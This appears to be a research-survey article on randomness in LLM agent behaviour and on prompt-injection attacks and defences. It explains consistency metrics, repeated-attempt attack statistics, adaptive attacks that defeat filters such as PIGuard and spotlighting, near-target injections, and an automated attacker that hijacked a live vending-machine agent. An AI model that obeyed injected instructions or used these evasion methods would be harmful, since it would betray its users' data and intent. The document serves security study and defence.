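*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) follows one such case token by token. The open model Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a toolkit for building websites, steps through pages of results. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one planned to "search for the Paginator class" and the other to "check the Django source code". The first run searched only the correct file, but inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole folder, read more of the surrounding code and solved the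 task.

The case comes from 60,000 runs. Bjarnason and colleagues gave three open models 500 programming tasks each, with two different harnesses and two temperature settings, and repeated every combination ten times. The share of solved tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and the worst of the ten repetitions. Setting the temperature to zero did not narrow these differences. It meant that two runs of one model, DeepSWE-preview, typically first differed at the 56th token instead of the 5th, which is still very early in a run that may last thousands of tokens.

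Lowering the temperature also made DeepSWE-preview worse. In one harness, it solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and only 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2 did about equally well at both settings. A developer who lowers the temperature to make an agent more predictable should therefore check that it still does its job.

### How consistent are tool calls?

The share of solved tasks doesn't show whether two successful runs did the same things. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) instead compares the tool calls, using two scores that range from 0 to 1.

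Tool-sequence similarity (TSS) compares the names of the tools and their order. For two runs with sequences s and s′, it is

1 − EditDist(s, s′) / max(|s|, |s′|)

averaged over all pairs of runs. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. If one run of the mail assistant calls `list_events` and `send_message`, and another calls `search_threads` first, the distance is 1 and the longer sequence has three calls. The similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

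Argument consistency (AC) compares the values that go into the calls. At each step it takes the two sets of arguments, f and f′, and divides what they share by everything they contain:

|f ∩ f′| / |f ∪ f′|

Two emails with the same recipient and subject but different bodies share two of four distinct arguments, so they score 0.5. Two emails that differed only in recipient would also score 0.5, although that difference could be far more serious.

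Yagubyan wrote 19 tasks, such as looking up a contact, scheduling a meeting or answering a deliberately vague request for help with tomorrow's meetings. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so all variation came from the models. Each of six models ran every task ten times at a temperature of 1, producing 1,140 traces.

The average TSS was 0.87 and the average AC was 0.69. Yagubyan concludes that agents reliably repeat a procedure but vary in how they fill in its details. However, part of the gap comes from how the scores work. AC compares calls at the same position in each run. In the example with the extra mailbox search, every call moves down one place, so AC is zero even if both runs sent the same email.

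Behaviour was less consistent for vague requests (AC 0.52) than for clear ones (AC 0.72). This difference was larger than the differences between models, so a developer may gain more from describing the task precisely than from changing the model. Fewer than 5% of final replies matched exactly, so an automatic test that compares replies word for word would fail nearly every time.

In 60% of the cases where two runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps. Yagubyan therefore suggests that a monitor could check just those two. But even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so most runs had few later steps where they could differ. An agent that makes hundreds of calls might show a different pattern.

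Agents succeeded more often when they behaved consistently. They completed 90.2% of runs correctly where TSS was at least 0.90, compared with 61.2% where it was lower. AC had no significant relation to success. The TSS result is partly built into the test, because a run counted as correct only if it used every necessary tool, and leaving one out also lowers TSS. It would be risky to conclude from the AC result that differences in arguments are harmless.

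Such differences were clearly not harmless in a test by Bellibatlu and colleagues. They had two small open models carry out 50 tasks with patients' records, five times each at two temperatures, and compared the medical orders the models placed. At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model placed an order in at least one run of 43 tasks. The orders differed between runs in all 43, and in 28 they differed in a recorded value, a dose or the substance to be tested. For 26 tasks, the model placed an order in some runs and none in others. The usual pass-or-fail score hid much of this, since the model failed 22 of the 43 tasks in every run. Both models were weak, and the larger one passed only 18% of its runs at that temperature, so the rates shouldn't be applied to a commercial assistant.

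### Do newer models behave more consistently?

The models in Yagubyan's study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models do better on short tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) lists results for repeated runs of simple tool tasks. GPT-4o solved a deduplication task in four runs out of ten, while GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 solved it every time. GPT-4o-mini failed all ten runs, so its results were as consistent as those of the models that always succeeded.

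Longer tasks still produce large differences. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, three runs of one task scored between 0 and 0.679 out of 1, although the software started from the same state each time. Variation was greatest on tasks involving several applications, where an agent has more decisions to make and an early difference has longer to grow. In *ARIA*, Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026) likewise found that an agent testing car displays gave more stable results in simpler scenarios.

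Average scores, by contrast, often look steady. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, GPT-5.4's success rate had a standard deviation of only 1.21 percentage points over three complete repetitions. Individual results can still vary a lot. If an agent had a one-half chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks, its overall success rate would have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, because the lucky and unlucky results would mostly cancel out. In Khurana's *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), the overall pass rate of a system that builds data pipelines stayed within 4 points, but 22% of the tasks did not have the same outcome in every run. Such variation matters more to the user of a mail assistant, who depends on the individual result, than to someone comparing two models by their averages.

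Most of these measures need complete runs. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate, partway through a run, how far repeated runs would diverge from that point on (*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, 2026). If the estimate proves reliable outside the tests, a developer could use it to stop an agent before it acts.

### How errors add up over many steps

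Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one failed step ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 95% per step, an agent completes ten steps about 60% of the time and twenty steps about 36% of the time. To complete ten steps 95% of the time, it would need about 99.5% per step.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Real agents violate all three assumptions. If an agent notices and corrects half of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and it completes ten steps about 78% of the time. Coding agents routinely correct mistakes by reading the error message and trying again, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent to the wrong person.

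Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose an agent never fails on half of its tasks and succeeds at only 90% of the steps on the other half. It averages 95% per step, but it completes about 67% of its ten-step tasks, rather than the 60% the simple formula predicts, because the failures all fall on the same half. The result can also be worse than the formula predicts, for instance if later steps are harder because the context has grown long or contains an earlier mistake. The formula shows why a small error rate matters in a long task, but a developer who wants to know how often an agent will finish has to measure whole runs.

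### The chance that every run succeeds

An assistant that sends the schedule every morning has to succeed each time. For this kind of reliability, the relevant measure is pass^k, the chance that all k runs of the same task succeed, whereas pass@k is the chance that at least one does.

Two assistants can have the same average success rate and very different values of pass^k. Suppose one always succeeds on 80% of its tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of succeeding on any task in each run. Both average 80%, but the chance of succeeding on a task in all five of five runs (pass^5) is 80% for the first and 33% (0.8⁵) for the second. The first assistant's owner can also learn which tasks to avoid giving it.

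To estimate pass^k, testers run a task m times, count the c successes, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successful ones. For a task with eight successes in ten runs, pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. The testers then average the results over all tasks.

Recent tests cover auditing (*FinancialAuditBench*, 2026), office workflows (*One Success Isn't Reliability*, 2026) and programming in a game engine (*OpenGameEval*, 2026). The fifth column below shows what pass^k would be if a model had the same chance of success on every run of every task.

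| Test and model | k | One run | All k runs | All k runs, if every task were equally hard | At least one of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FinancialAuditBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 44% | 5% | 87% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 44% | 13% | 0.1% | 76% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% | 79.1% |
| *OpenGameEval*, Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 65.5% | 48.8% | 12% | 80.4% |

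The actual figures are far higher than those in the fifth column because some tasks are easy for the models and others are nearly impossible. In the office workflows, Claude Opus 5 solved 241 tasks in all twenty attempts and failed 106 in all twenty. About a third of the tasks still had mixed results, and a single success on one of these would have given its developer false confidence.

Stronger models are often more consistent, though not always. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on long chains of dependent requests to other programs. In five attempts, every model solved between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. The strongest models' success rates were only 1.8 to 3.8 points lower when all five attempts had to succeed than on a single run, while GPT-5.4 mini's was 26.3 points lower. In the office workflows, however,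 the open model Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once in twenty attempts, more than any other model, but only 17.6% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single runs and second when all twenty attempts had to succeed.

Such gaps tend to be smaller on easier tasks. According to *GRADUS* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 90% of single runs on τ²-bench, a customer service test, and in all three runs on 82% of the tasks.

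The right measure depends on whether someone can pick out the good attempt. A programmer can let an agent try five times and keep the version that passes the tests, so pass@5 fairly describes the agent's value. Nobody can choose among emails that have already been sent, so pass^k is the better guide for an agent that sends them. An attacker who can try several times needs only one success.

### What identical output would not guarantee

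If a provider removed all the randomness and returned exactly the same bits for the same context every time, developers could reproduce a failure from a saved context and study it. They could also tell whether a change to the software had caused a change in behaviour.

The answers could still be wrong, and would then be wrong every time. Some failures already repeat without any such guarantee. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, includes a type of task on which 11 of 13 agents did not get a single case right in all three attempts. The poor results persisted when the agents tried the same cases again, so retrying after failures like these mostly wastes time.

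A system that always gives the same output for one request may still give a very different output for a slightly different request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency (the same behaviour under the same conditions) from robustness (tolerable behaviour when conditions change). Bjarnason and colleagues cite earlier research in which changes to spacing, punctuation or capital letters substantially shifted models' scores without changing the meaning. A deterministic assistant might send the schedule correctly when the user types "email it to John" but leave out an appointment when the user types "send it to John".

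The same context hardly ever recurs in daily use, because the calendar changes, new messages arrive, and the date moves on. Determinism ensures the same output only for an identical sequence of tokens, so it would do little to make tomorrow's run match today's.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, suggest asking which differences between runs affect something that a later step uses. By that standard, it doesn't matter whether a schedule email opens with "Dear John" or "Hi John", but it does matter which address it goes to.

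## How variable output changes the odds of an attack

Variation between runs gives an attacker more chances. Suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1%, ten attempts give the attacker about a 10% chance of success, and a hundred give 63%.

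An attacker can make a hundred attempts by sending the same email to a hundred users of the same assistant, rather than a hundred emails to one person. An email that stays in a mailbox also gets another chance to work whenever the assistant retrieves it. Deterministic output would not remove these chances, because the attacker could still reword the email or wait for the rest of the context to change.

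### AgentDojo and the effect of repetition

Much of the research on these attacks tests agents in simulated workplaces from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The four workplaces are an office (with email, calendar and cloud storage), a Slack messaging service, a bank and a travel agency. The office has 40 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and six injection tasks, such as sending a security code to the attacker. Each pairing of a user task with an injection task is one test case, which makes 240 for the office and 629 in all. The collection has since grown to over 900 test cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

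The software places the injected text where an outsider could have written it, such as the body of an email. After the run, ordinary code checks whether the agent took actions such as sending a message or moving money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack it too. They measure how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so under attack without harmful side effects, and how often the attacker's goal is met. The first two matter because an agent that did nothing would have a perfect security score.

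Attacks on GPT-4o worked 92% of the time in the Slack environment but never worked for one travel task, in which the agent had to both book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test of repeated attacks. CAISI tried five injection tasks, ranging from a harmless email to a ransom scheme, on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25. The attacks stayed the same, so the increase came from variation in the agent's behaviour.

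If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. The formula fails here because, as with pass^k, the average hides differences in success rates between tasks. Repeating an attack adds little on tasks where it almost always works or almost never does.

### The Claude Opus 4.5 figures

Widely quoted results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, follow the same pattern. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) gives the numbers from a chart in Anthropic's announcement. The third column below is calculated from the formula with p = 4.7%.

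| Attempts | Published success rate | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

These figures come from the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts only for ART, while its results for Shade, an automated attacker, are for 1 and 200 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also attributes the figures to a Gray Swan benchmark, but Narisetty and colleagues attribute them to Shade in coding environments. Gray Swan also makes Shade, which may explain the confusion. The card has one ART chart for indirect injections alone and another that adds direct attacks, and the title of the announcement's chart, "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", could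 fit either.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the public competition that ART grew out of. Almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make agents break their rules, and the organisers kept 4,700 successful attacks across 44 scenarios. For each number of attempts, they measure the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. A second attempt may use a different text from the first, so these shares reflect both the model's randomness and differences between attacks, whereas CAISI's test isolated the randomness.

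A simple model shows how differences between scenarios can produce the gap. Suppose that the attacks never succeed in 37% of the scenarios and that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the rest. The overall success rate is then 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, which almost exactly matches the published figures. Three figures can't establish that the scenarios really divide this way, and a better attack might succeed where these fail. But in the model, the curve flattens because a hundred attempts are enough to succeed in nearly every scenario where these attacks can work, so more attempts of the same kind would achieve little.

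*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found a similar pattern in attempts to make models produce harmful text. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over many requests shrinks more slowly because a few requests with very low success rates dominate it. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each request its own success rate and uses a few attempts per request to estimate how likely a larger number is to succeed.

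These differences depend partly on how much the user leaves open. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how precisely the user had described them. A standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user had let outside text determine the action, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The rates for two more precise kinds of task were 63.9% and 43.3%. Vague requests also made agents less consistent in Yagubyan's tests, so precise requests may reduce both inconsistency and the risk of a successful attack.

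The gap between models also depends on the number of attempts. With one attempt, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 12.5% of the time, 2.7 times the rate for Opus 4.5. With a hundred attempts, the rate for Gemini 3 Pro was 92.0%, only about 1.5 times the rate for Opus 4.5. Later models do better. The Decoder reports a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 on a newer Gray Swan test.

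### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate can be a share of attempts or a share of scenarios, and the two may differ greatly for the same data. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report both for a later competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, the agent also had to leave that action out of its reply to the user. Of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%.

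The formula overestimates here too. If the 12,000 attempts had been spread evenly, each scenario would have received about 324. With a uniform 0.5% chance of success, those attempts would have broken about 30 scenarios instead of 13. The attempts weren't spread evenly, which may account for part of the difference.

Both figures are correct. The share of attempts that succeed indicates how much work an attack takes, while the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeds indicates how much of an application a persistent group could reach. The success rate within k attempts is also a share of scenarios, but it fixes the number of attempts, which makes it easier to compare between models.

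The results for Opus 4.5 show how much the choice matters.

| Test | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Successful attempts | 0.5% |
| Competition | Scenarios broken at least once | 35% |
| Replay of 2,679 attacks that had beaten at least one model | Successful attacks | 2.5% |
| ART | Scenarios broken within 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63.0% |
| Shade, coding, with extended thinking | Success within 1 and 200 attempts | 0.3%, 10.0% |
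| Browser use, no added safeguards | Successful attacks among those the model encountered | 8.0% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic, which gives 1.4% for the same test with its improved safeguards switched on. The rows also differ in their scenarios and in whether the model could reason at length before acting, so they can't be used to rank the situations by danger. Many developers publish less than this. A 2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic showed how the attack success rate grew with repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5.

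An attack can also succeed by luck. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks on the models where they had first succeeded, many failed. At least half worked again on Claude and GPT models. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore proposes counting an attack as successful only if all k attempts succeed, the attacker's equivalent of pass^k. This stricter count identifies dependable attacks, but it would understate the danger to a mail assistant, where leaking even one message does harm.

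### Static and adaptive evaluation

In a static evaluation, the attacks are fixed beforehand, however often the testers run them, while in an adaptive evaluation the attacker revises them after seeing how the target responds. ART's hundred attempts are static, and Anthropic warns that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would probably succeed more often.

Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks, and wrote that it was not meant to be a static benchmark. But many papers have used only the attacks that came with it, and *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as static.

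The strongest existing attack on CAISI's Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent succeeded 11% of the time in the office environment. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks for that model and tested them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

Ma and colleagues automated the rewriting of injections. A second language model takes the results so far, generates possible reasons for the failures, and writes a new injection. Its only feedback is how often each injection succeeds, which a real attacker could often measure by counting the payments or messages that arrive. PIGuard, a filter that detects injected instructions, had blocked every static attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but after six rounds of rewriting, the attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose only from zero to 4.6%.

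Static tests can also make a useless defence look effective. With no defence in place, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of cases, so any filter placed in front of that model would have appeared to work.

An adaptive test isn't necessarily harder for a model to withstand. Shade, which is adaptive, was less likely to break Opus 4.5 within 200 attempts than ART was within ten. Gray Swan had picked ART's attacks because they worked on several models, and the two tests used different scenarios.

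### Reading a result of zero

A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on an attack's success rate at about 3% after zero successes in 100 attempts, and at about 0.1% after zero in 3,000.

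Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* describes how Fernando Irarrázaval challenged the public to extract secrets by email from an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Its instructions prohibited revealing credentials or running commands because of an email. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, on the success rate per attempt.

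That bound would apply to similar emails sent to the same assistant. It is weak evidence about the same model with other instructions or tools. According to VentureBeat, attack success rates in Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 78.6%, depending on the type of environment and the number of attempts.

The rule also requires independent attempts, and repeated runs of one scenario are not independent evidence about other scenarios. If a developer runs one scenario 300 times and the attack never succeeds, the 1% bound applies only to that scenario. The bound would apply to that kind of scenario in general if the developer had instead run 300 different ones, chosen at random, once each.

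The choice of what to count as a trial can greatly change the conclusion, as Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 4.5 shows. With extended thinking, Shade had no successes even after 200 attempts per scenario. The other rates after 200 attempts in the same table are 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%, all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 scenarios. Treating every attempt as independent would give 2,800 trials and an upper bound of 0.1% on the success rate per attempt. Treating each scenario as one trial gives an upper bound of about 20% on the share of similar scenarios that the same attacker could break. The result is still much better than the 28.6% without extended thinking, but many similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

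### Consequences for testing and monitoring

These results suggest that passing a security test once is weak evidence that an application is secure, though no experiment described here tested this directly. An attack that works 5% of the time will fail in 19 out of 20 tests on average, and a developer would need to run it 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Those runs would still cover only one wording in one scenario, so it seems wise to repeat each test several times and use the rest of the testing budget on new scenarios and on attackers who can adapt.

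Ordinary variation probably also makes attacks harder to notice, though this too is an inference from separate findings. Yagubyan found that agents vary more in the arguments of their tool calls than in the order of the calls, and Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker may only need to change an argument in a call the user wanted anyway. The harmful actions in the competition were also close to the agent's real work. In one scenario, an assistant checking for urgent mail marked an important deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

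Suppose a monitor flags 2% of normal emails because their wording or length is unusual, and one email in 10,000 results from an injection. Even if the monitor caught every malicious email, it would raise about 200 false alarms for each one. Some arguments are easier to check. The wording of the schedule email may change every morning, but John Doe's address should not, so a different address would stand out, while a false appointment in the text might not.

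## Training and filtering against injected instructions

Some defences try to stop the model from following injected text, whereas a monitor that checks an email's recipient acts after the model has decided to send the email. Developers can mark untrusted text, train the model to disregard instructions in it, or screen it with a separate program. These methods lower the probability of a harmful action but don't rule it out, because none of them limits in advance which tool calls the model may make.

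### Marking untrusted text

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft introduced spotlighting in 2024. The software alters untrusted text, such as an email, before the model reads it. The developer's instructions explain the alteration and tell the model not to obey anything written that way. The simplest version puts a marker before and after each email. Another puts an unusual character between all the words, so that "forward all mail" becomes "forward^all^mail". A third rewrites the email in a code such as Base64, which represents text as letters and digits, and the model must decode it.

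An attacker who can guess the marker can write it into the email and appear to end the untrusted part early, so the software should pick a new marker at random each time. A character inserted between the words is harder to escape because it marks the whole text. Base64 encoding marks the text most clearly, but weaker models make mistakes when they decode it, and those mistakes end up in the summary. Hines and colleagues reported that spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT models from over 50% to below 2%, though they tested it against a fixed set of attacks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists spotlighting among Microsoft's defences, alongside hardened system prompts and a screening service called Prompt Shields.

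Spotlighting needs no training, so it is easy to add. It assumes that attackers can't imitate the marking and that a model able to identify untrusted text won't follow instructions in it. The second assumption is doubtful, because models in the *ASIDE* experiments could distinguish data from instructions, from the first layer onwards, and still followed some of the instructions in the data.

### Training a ranking of sources

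In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to rank instructions by source, with the developer's first, then the user's, and then text from third parties.

The training examples teach the model to follow a lower-ranked instruction that is compatible with the higher-ranked ones, as when a customer asks a shop's bot to answer in Spanish, and to answer as though a conflicting instruction were not there. The researchers simplified this rule for web pages and tool results by treating every instruction in them as conflicting. That works for summarising a stranger's email, but not for the landlord's notice, where the user wants the agent to act on what it reads.

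The method assumes that an attacker can write only in the lowest-ranked part of the context. Whether that is true depends on how the software assigns ranks. An email that arrives as a tool result gets the lowest rank, while the same email pasted into the user's request gets the user's rank.

### Training on examples of attacks

StruQ (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2025) combines a filter with fine-tuning. The software reserves certain marker tokens for separating the request from the data and deletes any copies of them from the data. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples, some with an instruction injected into the data, in which the correct response always answered the user's request.

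SecAlign, by an overlapping group of researchers, also trains the model away from the wrong answer. Each example has an input x that contains an injection, a good answer y₊ that does what the user asked, and a bad answer y₋ that does what the injection asked. Training minimises this loss:

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

π is the model during training, and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before training. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly departures from the frozen copy affect the loss.

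Suppose the user wants a summary of an email, and the email contains an instruction to forward a confidential thread. The summary is y₊ and the forwarding call is y₋. At the start, π equals π₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the summary and halves that of the forwarding call, the bracket rises to log 4. With β = 1, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. Researchers can build such pairs automatically by pasting the instruction from one ordinary training example into the data of another.

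Both methods assume that the attacker cannot produce a genuine marker and that new injections will resemble the ones in training. A model that has learned to ignore abrupt, irrelevant commands may still follow a polite request that fits the task.

### Screening with a separate classifier

A classifier is a second, usually much smaller model that reads a tool result and estimates whether it contains an injection. One version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters, small enough to check every incoming email. PIGuard and a classifier from Protect AI do the same job. DataFilter uses a language model to remove suspicious passages and passes the rest to the agent.

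Anthropic runs what it calls prompt injection probes in many of its products to inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Some products also offer "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that the two layers fail independently because one examines incoming data and the other examines outgoing actions. If each missed 10% of attacks and the misses were independent, 1% would pass both. But an injection that reads like a colleague's routine request, and asks the model to send an email the user might have sent anyway, could get past both for the same reason. The combined miss rate could then be as high as 10%.

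Classifiers can detect injected text only if it looks different from legitimate text, and the EchoLeak email did not. They can also remove harmless text that an agent needs. Ma and colleagues found that such errors by PIGuard and Protect AI's classifier reduced the share of ordinary tasks an agent completed by a quarter to a half on every model tested.

Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, from text filters to software that supervises tool calls, and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. The text filters were efficient but gave weak protection against sophisticated attacks. Supervising tool calls set firmer limits but used up to three times as much computation or made the agent refuse complex tasks.

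### Attackers who know the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against injections and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model break its own rules), including spotlighting, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and PIGuard. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, whereas most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

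They did this by scaling up general methods, without needing a new trick for each target. Some attacks used gradients, which show how a small change in the text would change the model's output. Others used reinforcement learning, random search or human ingenuity. All of them repeatedly tried an attack, measured how close it came to succeeding, and revised it.

Ma and colleagues describe this attacker as maximally strong, with access to the model's weights, a great deal of computing power and full knowledge of the defence. An attacker who emails a commercial assistant has none of these, so the 90% figure does not predict how often criminals will succeed. It does undermine the near-zero figures, which mostly came from testing defences against attacks that were not designed to defeat them. The same thing had happened in image recognition, where one group in 2020 broke thirteen defences whose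 designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

Researchers have continued to test their defences mainly on old attacks that use hand-written templates, even though 14 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed used automated optimisation.

### A cheaper attacker and vague requests

AutoDojo, an automated attack, is closer to what an outsider could do. The attacker doesn't know which defence is running or what the user will ask, but can put text in one place the agent reads, such as a hotel review. Ma and colleagues scored each version of that text across all the user requests that would lead an agent to read it.

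Even this attacker got past the filters fairly often when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. Between the static and the adaptive attack, the share of cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's task rose from zero to 28.0% with PIGuard, from 12.6% to 33.4% with DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% with Protect AI's classifier. GPT-4o-mini is an old and easily misled model, and a newer one would resist more attacks itself, leaving fewer for a filter to stop. The comparison between static and adaptive attacks is therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

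The filters did worst when the user had left the choice of action to outside text. On GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 46% to 54% of these cases against PIGuard, DataFilter and Protect AI's classifier. The rate against PIGuard was 54.2%, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified the action and all its details.

For example, if the user of the mail assistant types "send today's schedule to John Doe", an attacker who emails a request for payment has to get the model to do something unrelated. But if the user types "do whatever is on my to-do list", the attacker only needs to add an item to the list. That item is ordinary data, so a filter that looks for text resembling an attack has no basis for removing it. Some defences that restrict which actions an agent can take did not show this weakness.

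### Injections close to the user's own task

An attacker can also inject a request very similar to the user's. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this near-target prompt injection. In its example, a user wants a public announcement written from planning notes for a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. Older tests might add an instruction to abandon the announcement and print "HACKED". A near-target injection asks for the same announcement with the start time changed to 11 a.m., or with the organiser's private phone number included.

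Their benchmark, NTBench, uses a language model to write such attacks from a correct answer, and people check that the intended result is wrong or harmful. The researchers tested seven models on ordinary language tasks and agent tasks, with three attack attempts per case. They counted a case as broken if at least one attempt succeeded, and excluded errors that the model had also made in a run without an attack. The exclusion matters because a non-deterministic model may get the start time wrong even when it isn't attacked.

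On the language tasks, attacks meant to produce a wrong answer succeeded 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points more often than attacks with a fixed, unrelated goal. For attacks with a harmful goal, the difference was 1.7 to 17.3 points. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Chen and colleagues trained to resist injection, attacks with the unrelated goal succeeded in only 3.2% of cases, compared with 36.7% for attacks meant to produce a wrong answer and 18.4% for those with a harmful goal.

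All the models faced the same attacks, written in advance, so none was tailored to a particular model's weaknesses. The attack writer did have information that a real attacker would often lack, including the user's request and an accepted answer, though someone who emails an assistant can often guess that its user will ask for a summary. The Meta-SecAlign result suggests that training had partly taught the model to detect a change of subject, which is easier than detecting that an instruction came from the wrong source.

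### Training against an attacker that learns

Fixed training examples become outdated as attacks improve. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained with reinforcement learning, that searches for weaknesses in the company's browser agent. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a larger version that trains against models learning to resist it.

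GPT-Red and the defending models train against each other, a method called self-play. In each scenario, GPT-Red controls one piece of the environment, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool. It earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure. The defending models earn a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so they can't score well by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. OpenAI then used the trained GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, and it keeps GPT-Red inside the company.

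OpenAI first tested GPT-Red's strength as an attacker in a copy of the arena from the competition by Dziemian and colleagues. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI does not say how many attempts either side made, which could account for some of the gap. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that managed a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it made the live agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

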